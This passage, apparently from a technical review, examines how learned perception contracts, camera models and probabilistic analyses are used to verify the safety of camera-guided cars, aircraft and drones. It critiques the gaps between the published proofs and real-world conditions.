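- If a + b is 0.415 or more, it rejects the estimate.

The controller straightens up too early if the car seems closer to the line than it is, or seems to be turning towards it more sharply than it is. The contract limits these two errors but not the opposite ones, which only make the controller steer harder towards the line.

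A car, for example, is 1.0 m from the line and heading inwards at 0.13 radians, and perception estimates its angle correctly. The contract accepts distance estimates of 0.9 m and 1.5 m but rejects 0.8 m, because a + b is then 0.2 and y − φ − φ̂ is only 0.74. By the published equations, however, a car that acted on the 0.8 m estimate at 2.8 m/s would still move almost 2 cm closer to the line in the next step, so the contract rejects a harmless estimate. Such a contract is still correct, but it is harder for LaneNet to satisfy.

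The third step has a weakness. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and has limited numerical precision, so it sometimes returns a "counterexample" that the tree already rejects. Astorga and colleagues use a second solver, Z3, to detect these false alarms. When Gurobi returns only false alarms, they treat the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they have not technically proved it. The paper does not give the number of contracts accepted this way. The gap is probably small in practice, but it affects correctness, the half of the argument that is supposed to be proved.

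### How well the learned contracts did

The 24,144 simulated images for the car show roads of two, four and six lanes in daylight and at dawn. Perceptor searched for two forms of contract. One form uses only the errors in distance and heading, and the other uses the true and estimated values separately. The results below are for the relaxed invariant, under which 30 of the 40 regions count as safe.

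| Speed of the car | What the contract can refer to | Safe regions with a contract | Unsafe regions with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.8 m/s | true and estimated values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | true and estimated values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's text reports contracts for all 30 safe regions at both speed settings when the contract can refer to true and estimated values, but its results table lists only 26 at constant speed. The table is probably right, because a later comparison in the paper lists a total of 33 out of 40 for that setting, which matches 26 + 7.

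In an unsafe region, a contract covers only the harmless training pairs. Some pairs from LaneNet's training images violate the contract, so LaneNet doesn't conform to it there even on the training data. The contract describes which errors would be acceptable, but it cannot support a proof that the car is safe with LaneNet.

Astorga and colleagues then simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 new pairs, and checked whether the contract accepted each pair and whether the pair preserved the invariant. With the relaxed invariant, the two results matched for about 99.9% of pairs in safe regions for both forms of contract. In unsafe regions, they matched for 79.6% of pairs with contracts that use only errors and 88.6% with the other form. Astorga and colleagues don't specify which speed setting these figures are for.

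The 99.9% figure measures how often the contract's verdict agreed with whether an estimate was actually dangerous, not how often LaneNet conformed to its contract. A dangerous estimate that the contract rejects therefore counts as a success. If the contracts are correct, the only possible disagreement is a harmless estimate that the contract rejects, like the 0.8 m estimate above. The test is good evidence that contracts learned from one set of images also sort new images correctly, but it doesn't measure how often LaneNet made a dangerous error during the 800 drives.

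Sorting estimates correctly is useful on a test track, where other sensors can supply the ground truth. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The car then holds its heading when it should steer right. This error breaks the invariant at a higher speed but not at a low one, so a test run only at the low speed would miss it. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed because the contract must hold for every configuration with the same true percepts.

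For the crop-following robot, Perceptor used 7,733 simulated images to learn two forms of contract, one using errors alone and the other using true and estimated values. It found both forms for all 14 safe regions. It found the second form for all 11 unsafe regions but error-only contracts for only 4 of them, probably because the tolerable error changes with the robot's position even within one region. In 400 simulated runs, both forms agreed with the invariant on every pair in safe regions. In unsafe regions, agreement was 83.3% for error-only contracts and 99.5% for the others.

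Astorga and colleagues also compared Perceptor with the ball-shaped contracts of Hsieh and colleagues, using the lane-keeping car at constant speed. Computing a ball took about 5 seconds per region and always succeeded, while Perceptor took over 90 seconds and failed in some regions. But the balls left out many harmless errors. On average, they contained 94.7% of the harmless training pairs in safe regions and only 50.9% in unsafe ones, and in the worst region they contained none. Where Perceptor found a contract, it included practically all the harmless pairs. On test images from unsafe regions, agreement with the invariant was 56.8% for the balls and over 96% for Perceptor. In safe regions it was 96.4% and 99.9%, so the simpler method may be good enough where perception already works well.

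### Removing the conditions that perception cannot handle

Perceptor takes the range of lighting and roads as given, so if LaneNet fails at dawn, Perceptor can only exclude the failures from the contract. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) present DaRePC, an algorithm that searches for both a contract and a set of environmental conditions in which the contract is correct.

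DaRePC also reverses how Hsieh and colleagues size the error sets. The designer first chooses a target, such as 90% conformance. The algorithm draws enough samples for Hoeffding's inequality to apply, fits the network's average estimate by regression, and fits a radius that contains slightly more than the target share of the errors. The radius therefore comes from the data, and the controller's ability to tolerate errors of that size must still be checked.

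For this check, a reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the system could reach as long as perception's estimates satisfy the contract. If the set stays within the safety requirement at all times, DaRePC returns the contract and its conditions. If the set is entirely outside the requirement at some moment, DaRePC reports a counterexample. If the set is only partly outside, DaRePC splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes some environmental conditions, learns a new contract and tries again.

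Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Its state has six dimensions, three for position and one each for yaw, pitch and speed. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate position, yaw and pitch. The aircraft descends from a height of 120 m along a slope of 3 degrees and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The conditions that vary are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

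After 12 rounds of refinement on about 40,000 samples, DaRePC found a contract with 92.4% measured conformance. The refinement removed many of the conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light. It also removed conditions where the ambient light was close to normal but the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees), because glare hid the points on the runway. Perception worked at the same sun angle when the ambient light was much dimmer, because the sun made up for the missing brightness. A designer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would have missed this combination.

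Simulated landings support the division. All 30 landings in the remaining conditions stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions did not. For a wider range of starting positions, DaRePC reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed.

The safety theorem, however, requires every estimate to conform. In the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates conformed (98.6%). The proof does not cover the remaining estimates, roughly 14 per landing, and one landing left the computed reachable set. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because a single bad estimate has little time to push it off course before a better one arrives. A perception contract cannot express this tolerance because it applies to each estimate separately. Astorga and colleagues list contracts over sequences of images as future work.

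The second system, a drone that flies through a series of gates, has a twelve-dimensional state. Its perception was so sensitive to conditions that Li and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 refinements, DaRePC kept a set of conditions around clear air and bright light, with 72.4% conformance. All 20 simulated flights in these conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 flights in fog or light outside this set were unsafe. The drone's position estimate also depends on earlier images, but the contract assumes that the same state and conditions always give the same estimate. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned flight path, which gives the estimator a realistic history but limits the result to that path.

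A newer method keeps the learning step and changes what counts as correct. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, require the system to converge to a target set instead of only staying within bounds. They use a *Lyapunov function* V, a number that measures how far the system is from where it should be, much like the V for the lane-keeping car. The contract M is correct if, outside the target set, V keeps falling whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives:

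∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every z in M(x), with W(x) > 0.

Here f gives the rate of change of the state x when the controller acts on the estimate z. For a landing aircraft, the target set contains the states where V is at most 6.48. An aircraft in this set is within 3.6 m of its planned path, since half of 3.6² is 6.48.

To check the condition, the algorithm divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on functions, to bound how fast V can change in each cell. If V might not decrease in some cell outside the target set, the algorithm removes more environmental conditions and learns a new contract. The remaining conditions form an operational design domain. Engineers usually define such a domain from judgement and experience, so deriving it from the controller's tolerance is an advance.

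Li and colleagues found such domains for landing in a simulator, with varying light and sun angle, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow. In Theorem 5, they state that the algorithm's output satisfies the full definition of a contract, which requires every estimate to conform. But their preceding sampling result shows only that conformance reaches the chosen target with high probability, so the theorem needs the extra assumption that every estimate conforms.

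### From simulated images to real ones

Apart from the solver problem in Perceptor, the safety proofs establish that the car or aircraft is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract. Only samples support the claim that the estimates satisfy it, and for the lane-keeping car some of the training images contradict that claim. Miao and colleagues write that contracts learned from data can be used to prove rigorously that a car does not leave its lane. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* also reported that Mitra's team had "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking and automated landing. Mitra is more careful in the article and calls the part about the network "a statistical guarantee".

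A conformance rate also means little without the distribution of states and conditions it was measured on. The landing contract had 92.4% conformance on the images used to learn it and 98.6% on images from simulated landings. For the drone, the figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. Within each pair, the contract and the perception software were the same, and only the choice of states and conditions differed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only while the distribution stays the same.

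The two methods that refine the conditions also have a statistical problem. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the contract is fixed before the test samples are drawn, but these methods fit the contract to the same samples they use to estimate conformance. This makes the estimate somewhat too favourable. With 40,000 samples and simple fitted functions, the bias is probably small, and the later simulations provide an independent check. Hsieh and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on separate images.

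Simulators make this work possible because they can render thousands of images under controlled conditions and supply the exact ground truth for each. On a real road, the ground truth has to come from other instruments, such as accurate GPS, which have their own errors. But conditions in a simulator vary only in the ways its designers chose. The published landing study describes the environment with two numbers, one for ambient light and one for the sun, although Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis for fog and rain. Neither number represents a dirty lens or a wet runway that reflects the sun, so the measured conformance gives no information about those conditions. The Google Earth images are closer to real airports, but their light and snow are still adjustable settings.

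Trials on real aircraft could narrow this gap. At the time of the Quanta article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aeroplane later that year. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told the magazine that landing involves two tasks, aligning the aircraft with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. The published landing contracts cover only alignment, so an aircraft could still land on a vehicle that its camera had missed, even if all its position estimates satisfied the contract.

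## Can conformance be proved rather than tested?

When a contract is learned from labelled images, the only evidence that a network conforms to it comes from samples. A proof would be stronger, and existing tools can prove properties of neural networks by showing that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output.

The hard part is describing the region of inputs. Two ranges are enough if the network's inputs are a distance and a speed. If the input is a camera image, the region must contain every image the camera could take in a given state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that for an aircraft on a runway, this would mean defining all the images that look like a runway. Many researchers have instead proved that a network's output changes little when the pixels of a given image change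 slightly. Such a proof covers sensor noise, but not different lighting or skid marks on the tarmac.

Researchers can prove conformance, or the safety of the whole system, if they replace the camera with a mathematical model. The proof covers everything the model can produce, but whether the model matches the real camera remains in doubt.

### Modelling the camera

Katz and colleagues studied a light aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from wing camera images, and the controller uses these estimates to steer. They replaced the camera with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator g takes the aircraft's state x and two extra numbers z, which represent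 everything else that affects the image, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

Connecting the generator to the perception network h gives a single network, h(g(x, z)), with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the states into small cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell and computed where the aircraft could go next. They proved that it stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds, for every image that the generator can produce. This proof covers the whole system without a separate contract. The combined network could also be used to prove conformance, by showing that h(g(x, z)) is in the contract's permitted set M(x) for all x and z.

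The proof depended on very small images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that 200 × 360 colour images were reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale ones, and that the original generator was replaced by a smaller network that imitates it. The training images show a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

A camera can also be modeled with geometry. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, use the equations of perspective to relate a landing aircraft's position to the image its camera takes. They then break the safety of the landing down into properties of the network that existing tools can verify. An engineer can read and check these equations, which is hardly possible with a trained generator. But perspective determines only where the runway's edges appear in the image, not how fog or glare changes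 them. Katz and colleagues had already criticized earlier geometric methods because an exact mapping from state to image often does not exist in complicated real scenes.

### Proving that a car stops in time

A GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a proof about them covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this with a network that renders what a camera would see. The "world model" in the title is this renderer, not a stored map like the one a plan checker uses. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and a few physical quantities determine its appearance. The paper's main new experiment has one such quantity, the height of the sun, and its range of 0 to 90 degrees is a small operational design domain.

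The test system is a simulated car that approaches a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image and another chooses how hard to brake. The procedure tries to prove that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle:

1. *Partition.* Divide the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.
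2. *Try to falsify.* In each cell, simulate thousands of random combinations of starting state and appearance. If the car hits the obstacle in any of them, mark the whole cell unsafe.
3. *Bound each step.* In the other cells, bound the images that the renderer can produce, then the braking commands that the networks can give for those images, then the next distance and speed. Repeat until the car has certainly stopped or may have hit the obstacle.
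4. *Refine.* If the bounds are too loose to decide, tighten them or split the cell into smaller parts and try again. The limit was 36 parts, except for three greyscale cells, where it was 144.
5. *Work backwards.* Compute which states could lead to a collision, and show that the car cannot reach any of them.

The bounds loosen because each step starts from the uncertainty of the last. For example, a cell might cover distances from 30.0 to 30.6 m and speeds from 15.0 to 15.3 m/s. If the image bounds show that the car brakes at between 60% and 70% of full force, the published equations give a next speed between 14.68 and 15.01 m/s. The speed range has grown from 0.30 to 0.33 m/s in one step of a twentieth of a second, and a run can last 238 steps.

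| Image model | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Renderer, colour | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Cai and colleagues developed the earlier method and also built the greyscale GAN. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell that Cai's group had left open, and they proved more than half of the safe cells safe by working backwards. They have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells.

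The camera affects the outcome in only about 30% of this benchmark's starting states. The simulated car slows by 2.53 m/s every second with the brakes off and by 7.93 m/s every second under full braking. These rates imply that about 38% of the starting states are safe whatever the network outputs, and that in about 32% the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes fully from the start. The earlier method proved 27% of the cells safe, so some of the cells it left undecided were safe even with the brakes off.

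The results also show a trade-off between accuracy and ease of proof. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with a smaller one of a simpler type. In a comparison limited to about 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and only 10 with one of the original type and size. But the smaller network had an average distance error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the larger one. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their bounds remain sound when the software that computes them makes rounding errors.

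### How well does the model match the camera?

A real camera may take an image that the model cannot produce, and even a complete proof about the model's images does not cover it. The researchers who build these models accept this objection and answer it mainly with measurements.

To measure what their generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues find the closest image it can produce to each training image and report the distribution of these distances. This is the right thing to measure, because the proof misses images that are far from everything the generator produces. But the measurement covers only the simulator's images. Even when the distance is small, the perception network might respond differently to the two images, so a proof would also need a bound on how much the network's output can change over that distance.

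Akinwande and colleagues compare rendered images with simulated frames held out of training. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, their colour renderer scores 0.82 and an earlier GAN with 130 times as many parameters scores 0.49. The higher score is not enough for the proof, because an average over 2,487 frames can be high even if the renderer never produces the rare image in which glare hides the obstacle.

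Akinwande and colleagues also cite work in which failures found in world models transferred to real systems, which is a good reason to search such models for failures. But the safety proof relies on the converse, that every collision possible in reality is also possible in the model. They state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and propose training on real camera data as a next step.

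### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Another approach analyses safety using only how often each true state leads to each estimate, without modelling the images. This is enough because the controller responds only to the perceived state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Of 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed to the right, for example, TaxiNet classified 1,017 correctly, 744 as straight ahead and 211 as pointing left.

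A smaller example shows how to calculate a probability of failure from such a table. Suppose an aircraft is either at the centre of the taxiway or at its edge, and a network classifies 1,000 test images of each position.

| True position | Classified as centre | Classified as edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 980 | 20 |
| Edge | 50 | 950 |

The controller goes straight if the estimate is "centre" and steers if it is "edge". Steering brings an aircraft at the edge back to the centre, but takes one at the centre to the edge. An aircraft that goes straight at the edge leaves the taxiway. Let c(n) and e(n) be the probabilities of leaving within n steps from the centre and from the edge. Then c(0) = e(0) = 0, and

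c(n) = 0.98 c(n−1) + 0.02 e(n−1),
e(n) = 0.05 + 0.95 c(n−1).

With a network that is right at least 95% of the time, an aircraft that starts from the centre has a probability of leaving the taxiway of 0 after one step, 0.001 after two and about 0.093 after a hundred.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a program that does such calculations for much larger models. Their model has five positions and three headings. Under its published probabilities, an aircraft on the centre line pointing straight ahead has a 39% chance of turning away at the first step and about a 1% chance of exceeding the 35-degree heading limit within two steps. The model is coarse, since a single step can change the heading by a whole category, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting the aeroplane's behaviour.

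The final statement has the form "the aircraft leaves the taxiway within N steps with probability p". Because p is estimated from a finite sample, Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute an interval that contains the true probability with 95% to 99% confidence. Within a two-hour limit, they could compute this interval only for N = 4. In doing so, they ignored errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported that an aircraft on the far left of the taxiway was on the right. But the data included only 398 images of aircraft on the far left, and zero errors in 398 images is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.75%.

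They address fidelity by explicitly assuming that the images are independent samples that represent the conditions of use, and that those conditions do not change. They call relaxing these assumptions "a challenging but important task for future research".

The model also draws a fresh estimate at every step, whereas real errors tend to persist. Suppose that in the small example low sun affects 5% of runs from start to finish, and that the network misclassifies every image of the edge in low sun and none otherwise. The confusion matrix is the same as before, but the aircraft now leaves the taxiway in 86% of hundred-step runs in low sun and in none of the other runs, so the calculated 9% is wrong for both kinds of run.

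### What would perception have to do?

A confusion matrix describes a particular network's errors. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the network out and calculate which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. They again use the taxiing aircraft, now with three positions and three headings, which give nine possible estimates.

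Their algorithm starts with a model of the controller and the aircraft in which any estimate can follow any true state. It finds every sequence of states and estimates that ends with the aircraft off the taxiway or turned too far. It then traces each failure back to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids the estimates that lead to failure. The result is the *weakest assumption*. The system is safe with a given perception module if and only if the module satisfies this assumption.

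As with the lane-keeping car, the tolerable error depends on the aircraft's state. When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right of it, only three of the nine estimates are safe, because only those make the controller turn left. One of the three is correct, one has the wrong position and one has the wrong heading. When the aircraft is equally far to the right but roughly parallel to the line, six of the nine are safe.

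A weakest assumption is a condition on whole sequences of estimates, so it can express requirements that a perception contract, which judges each estimate separately, cannot. It is also quick to compute because the calculation doesn't involve the network. With 303 possible estimates, it took 82 seconds.

But it does not prove that any network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this "infeasible", because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption as a specification for training and testing. Their industrial partner already uses such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

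They also derive a version that refers only to the estimates, which a monitor could check during operation. This is possible because past estimates determine past commands, and the modelled aircraft moves exactly as commanded, so the estimates also determine its position. If a real aircraft drifted in the wind, such a monitor would gradually become wrong.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

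An engineer who cannot prove that a camera network conforms may still be able to prove something about the other sensors. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines formal proofs, simulated tests and outright assumptions in one argument. Each piece of evidence supports a contract with a probability p and a confidence c, meaning that, with confidence c, the contract holds in at least a fraction p of scenarios. If two contracts have independent evidence, with values p₁, c₁ and p₂, c₂, then both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 and confidence c₁c₂. For example, two such contracts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, each at 99.9% confidence, both hold with probability at least 0.97, at about 99.8% confidence.

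The main example is a car that brakes automatically when it comes too close to the vehicle ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser readings are both within the permitted error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median of three numbers never falls outside the range between any two of them.

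Vin and colleagues prove this with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Both manufacturers' conditions hold in 35% of the scenarios, which leaves 65% to test. After eight hours of simulation, they could say with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenarios. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%, both at 99.9% confidence.

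The gain is real, but it comes from designing the system so that the proof does not depend on the camera. The simulated camera reading is the true distance plus random noise, with no image or network involved. The sensor guarantees and the 99% probability that the brakes work as specified are both assumptions. Even with these assumptions, the guarantee for the car allows a violation in one scenario out of 18. Vin and colleagues say that their test results are sound for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

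### Checking the model against new data

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure fidelity again whenever the system moves to a new environment. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues, they model perception by the frequency of its errors, but they use an interval for each frequency instead of a single number. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety across all frequencies within those intervals.

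In the two-position example, the 95% intervals for the error rates are 1.2% to 3.1% at the centre and 3.7% to 6.5% at the edge. If both rates are at their upper limits, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in about 18% of hundred-step runs, twice the earlier figure. The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new pairs of true and estimated states. They use these to compute a probability distribution over the new error frequencies, which gives the probability, 1 − γ, that the frequencies lie inside the old intervals. If they do, the old proof still applies. So, with confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Widening the intervals lets the proof apply to more environments but lowers the probability of safety it can guarantee.

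The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. In unchanged conditions, the agent succeeded in every run, although the proof guaranteed success in only 58% of runs. The computed confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from unchanged conditions. It was zero for ten data sets in which the researchers had added a constant error to the estimates, large enough to reduce the success rate to about half or less. They left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the test, because they could not establish whether the model still applied.

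The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. The theorem applies only if the error frequencies fall within the intervals in every state. Peper and colleagues compute a confidence for each state separately and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise produce an extremely low value. The median is 0.78, so up to half of the states may have a lower confidence. The model may fit badly in those states, which may include the ones where a perception error is most dangerous.

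## How can a robot act safely when it cannot check the contract at run time?

A running robot cannot test whether d̂ ≤ d + 0.4, because it has only the estimate d̂, not the true distance d. But it can use the contract to find a lower bound on d. If perception overstates distances by at most 0.4 m, a perceived distance of 1.30 m means that the person is at least 0.90 m away. The robot should take only actions that are safe at every distance in that range. Driving on would be unsafe at 0.90 m, so it brakes. The 1.45 m threshold is the same rule, worked out in advance.

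In the notation of Miao and colleagues, the preimage of an observation y is

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }.

If perception conforms to the contract, its output y is in M(x), the set of outputs the contract allows in the true state x. So x is in M⁻¹(y), the set of states in which the contract allows y, and an action that is safe in every state in that set is safe in the true state. The robot can look for such an action without knowing the true state.

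If a robot may only take actions that are safe in every state compatible with its observation, it may be unable to move at all. Suppose the detector occasionally misses a person 0.8 m away. A person could then be there even when the detector reports nobody, so the only action that is safe in every compatible state is to brake. Practical methods therefore use sets of possible states that contain the true state with high probability rather than with certainty.

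### Landing on a pad without knowing exactly where it is

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) introduced the term *inverse perception contract* for a map from a perceived value to a set that should contain the true value. They learn the map from data and define its error as the probability that the true value lies outside the set.

The test system is a quadcopter 36 cm wide that has to land on a pad. A motion-capture system measures the drone's position accurately, but the drone must find the pad with its camera. Image-processing software locates a printed marker on the pad relative to the camera, and the drone combines this with its own position to estimate where the pad is. The camera and the motion-capture system are not synchronised, so the image is older than the position reading and the estimate is wrong whenever the drone is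 moving.

A small neural network takes the drone's state, including its velocity, and the perceived position of the pad, and outputs the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. In training, Sun and colleagues penalised the network both when the pad lay outside the ellipsoid and when the ellipsoid was large. Without the second penalty, the network could have produced ellipsoids that always contained the pad but were too large to be useful to the drone.

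The drone must switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high above the pad. It measures the pad's position and computes the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid would fit inside the box, the drone flies to a point above the ellipsoid's centre and switches off. Otherwise, it flies towards the centre, stops at the ellipsoid's surface because the pad could be anywhere inside, and measures again.

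With the learned ellipsoids, the drone landed safely in all 10 runs. With a tiny ellipsoid around each estimate, it relied on its first measurement and failed in 9 of 10. The second measurement was more accurate in these runs, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. If the measurements did not improve, the drone would keep measuring.

They also tested how well the contract held when they changed the size of the camera buffer, a software setting that determines how far the images lag behind. With a buffer of one image, the setting used for training, the pad was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. With buffers of two, three, four and five images, this rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. The drone, the pad and the room stayed the same, so the conditions under which an inverse contract holds have to include details as small as a buffer size.

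Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, but it is probably too loose to be useful here, and the measured error rates are better evidence. The limit includes the term (12L/α)√(p/N), where p is the number of weights in the network, N is the number of training samples, L bounds how sharply the result changes with the weights, and α is a constant in the training penalty. With 5,000 samples and 8,192 weights between the two hidden layers alone, this term is more than 15L/α, so the limit exceeds 100% unless L is very small compared with α.

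### Acting on the riskiest state

Checking an action against every state in a set can take too long for a moving car. Miao and colleagues instead pick the riskiest state in the set and let the controller act as if that state were the true one. For the braking robot, the riskiest state would be the shortest distance compatible with the observation.

The set comes from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each query draws new weights, so repeated queries with the same observation give a set of slightly different possible states. The network was trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and observations from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. A risk function J then scores each state by how close the car is to the vehicle ahead, to the edge of the lane, or to facing across the road. The controller receives the highest-scoring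 state in M⁻¹(y) ∩ R. States outside the invariant set R can be ignored because the proof shows, step by step, that the car never leaves R.

The proof also requires that any command that keeps a riskier state in R keeps a less risky state in R. This is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for a near obstacle is also enough for a far one. It fails for steering. A car at the left edge of the lane has to steer right, and the same command would take a car at the right edge out of the lane. No risk function can avoid this, because one of the two states must score at least as high as the other. The method is therefore sound for steering only if the set never contains states that need opposite commands.

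Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the real detector and lane network, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of these 45 and in all nine clear-weather scenarios. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe merely by driving very slowly.

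The researchers trace the 12 remaining failures to sets that missed the true state, but this is probably only part of the explanation. On test data, the sets contained the true state for 91.2% of observations. At that rate, a run with 280 observations would include about 25 misses, so the successful runs probably had misses too. The choice of controller also made a large difference. Nine of the failures occurred with a controller based on a steering rule called Pure Pursuit, three with one based on the Stanley rule, and none with a simpler geometric controller, although all three used the same perception and learned network. Some controllers evidently tolerate a few misses better than others, or keep the car in states where misses are rarer.

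### Continuous commands

A motor controller chooses a speed or a torque from a continuous range, many times a second. Engineers often keep such a system safe with a *control barrier function* B(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Suppose the state changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u under the command u. Then B changes at the rate p(x) + q(x)u, where p = ∇B·F is the part that happens without control and q = ∇B·G is the effect of the command. The controller may use any u that satisfies

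p(x) + q(x)u ≥ −α(B(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all.

This condition requires the true state x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with one that uses an estimate x̂ whose error is at most ε. What they want is a single command that satisfies the inequality in every state compatible with the measurement. Since this is hard to compute directly, they subtract the most that the error could matter:

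p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(B(x̂)).

L_p, L_α and L_q are upper limits on how much p, α(B) and q can change per unit change in the state. B is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if a suitable command exists, with a small margin, for every measurement the system could receive in the safe set.

Suppose a robot controls its speed u directly and must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. Let B = d − 0.5 and α(B) = B. With perfect perception, the condition is u ≤ d − 0.5, so the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away. Because p is 0 and q is always −1, only L_α = 1 contributes to the margin, and the robust condition is u ≤ d̂ − 0.5 − ε. If the perceived distance is 1.5 m with an error of up to 0.4 m, the robot may approach at no more than 0.6 m/s.

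The term L_q‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state, as with a Segway, whose response to its motors depends on its tilt. A stronger command then has a more uncertain effect. If εL_q is at least as large as ‖q(x̂)‖, no command is guaranteed to help, and the system must be safe without intervention. Dean and colleagues also rearrange the condition to find the largest tolerable error in each state. Engineers can use these limits to decide where perception has to be accurate and where to collect more training images.

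The method was tested on a simulated Segway, with a model trained on 800 camera images estimating its position and tilt. The ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust version with ε = 0.2 kept it inside. The proof does not quite cover this run, because the largest error was 0.201, just over the assumed limit. The L constants may also be too low, since they were estimated from the steepest slopes between points on a grid, which may miss steeper ones in between.

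Sometimes no command satisfies the robust inequality, so engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition for a penalty. The controller then always has a command to give, but the guarantee no longer holds. The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. A camera in a corridor violates this assumption, because it takes the same image whether or not somebody is standing behind a pillar.

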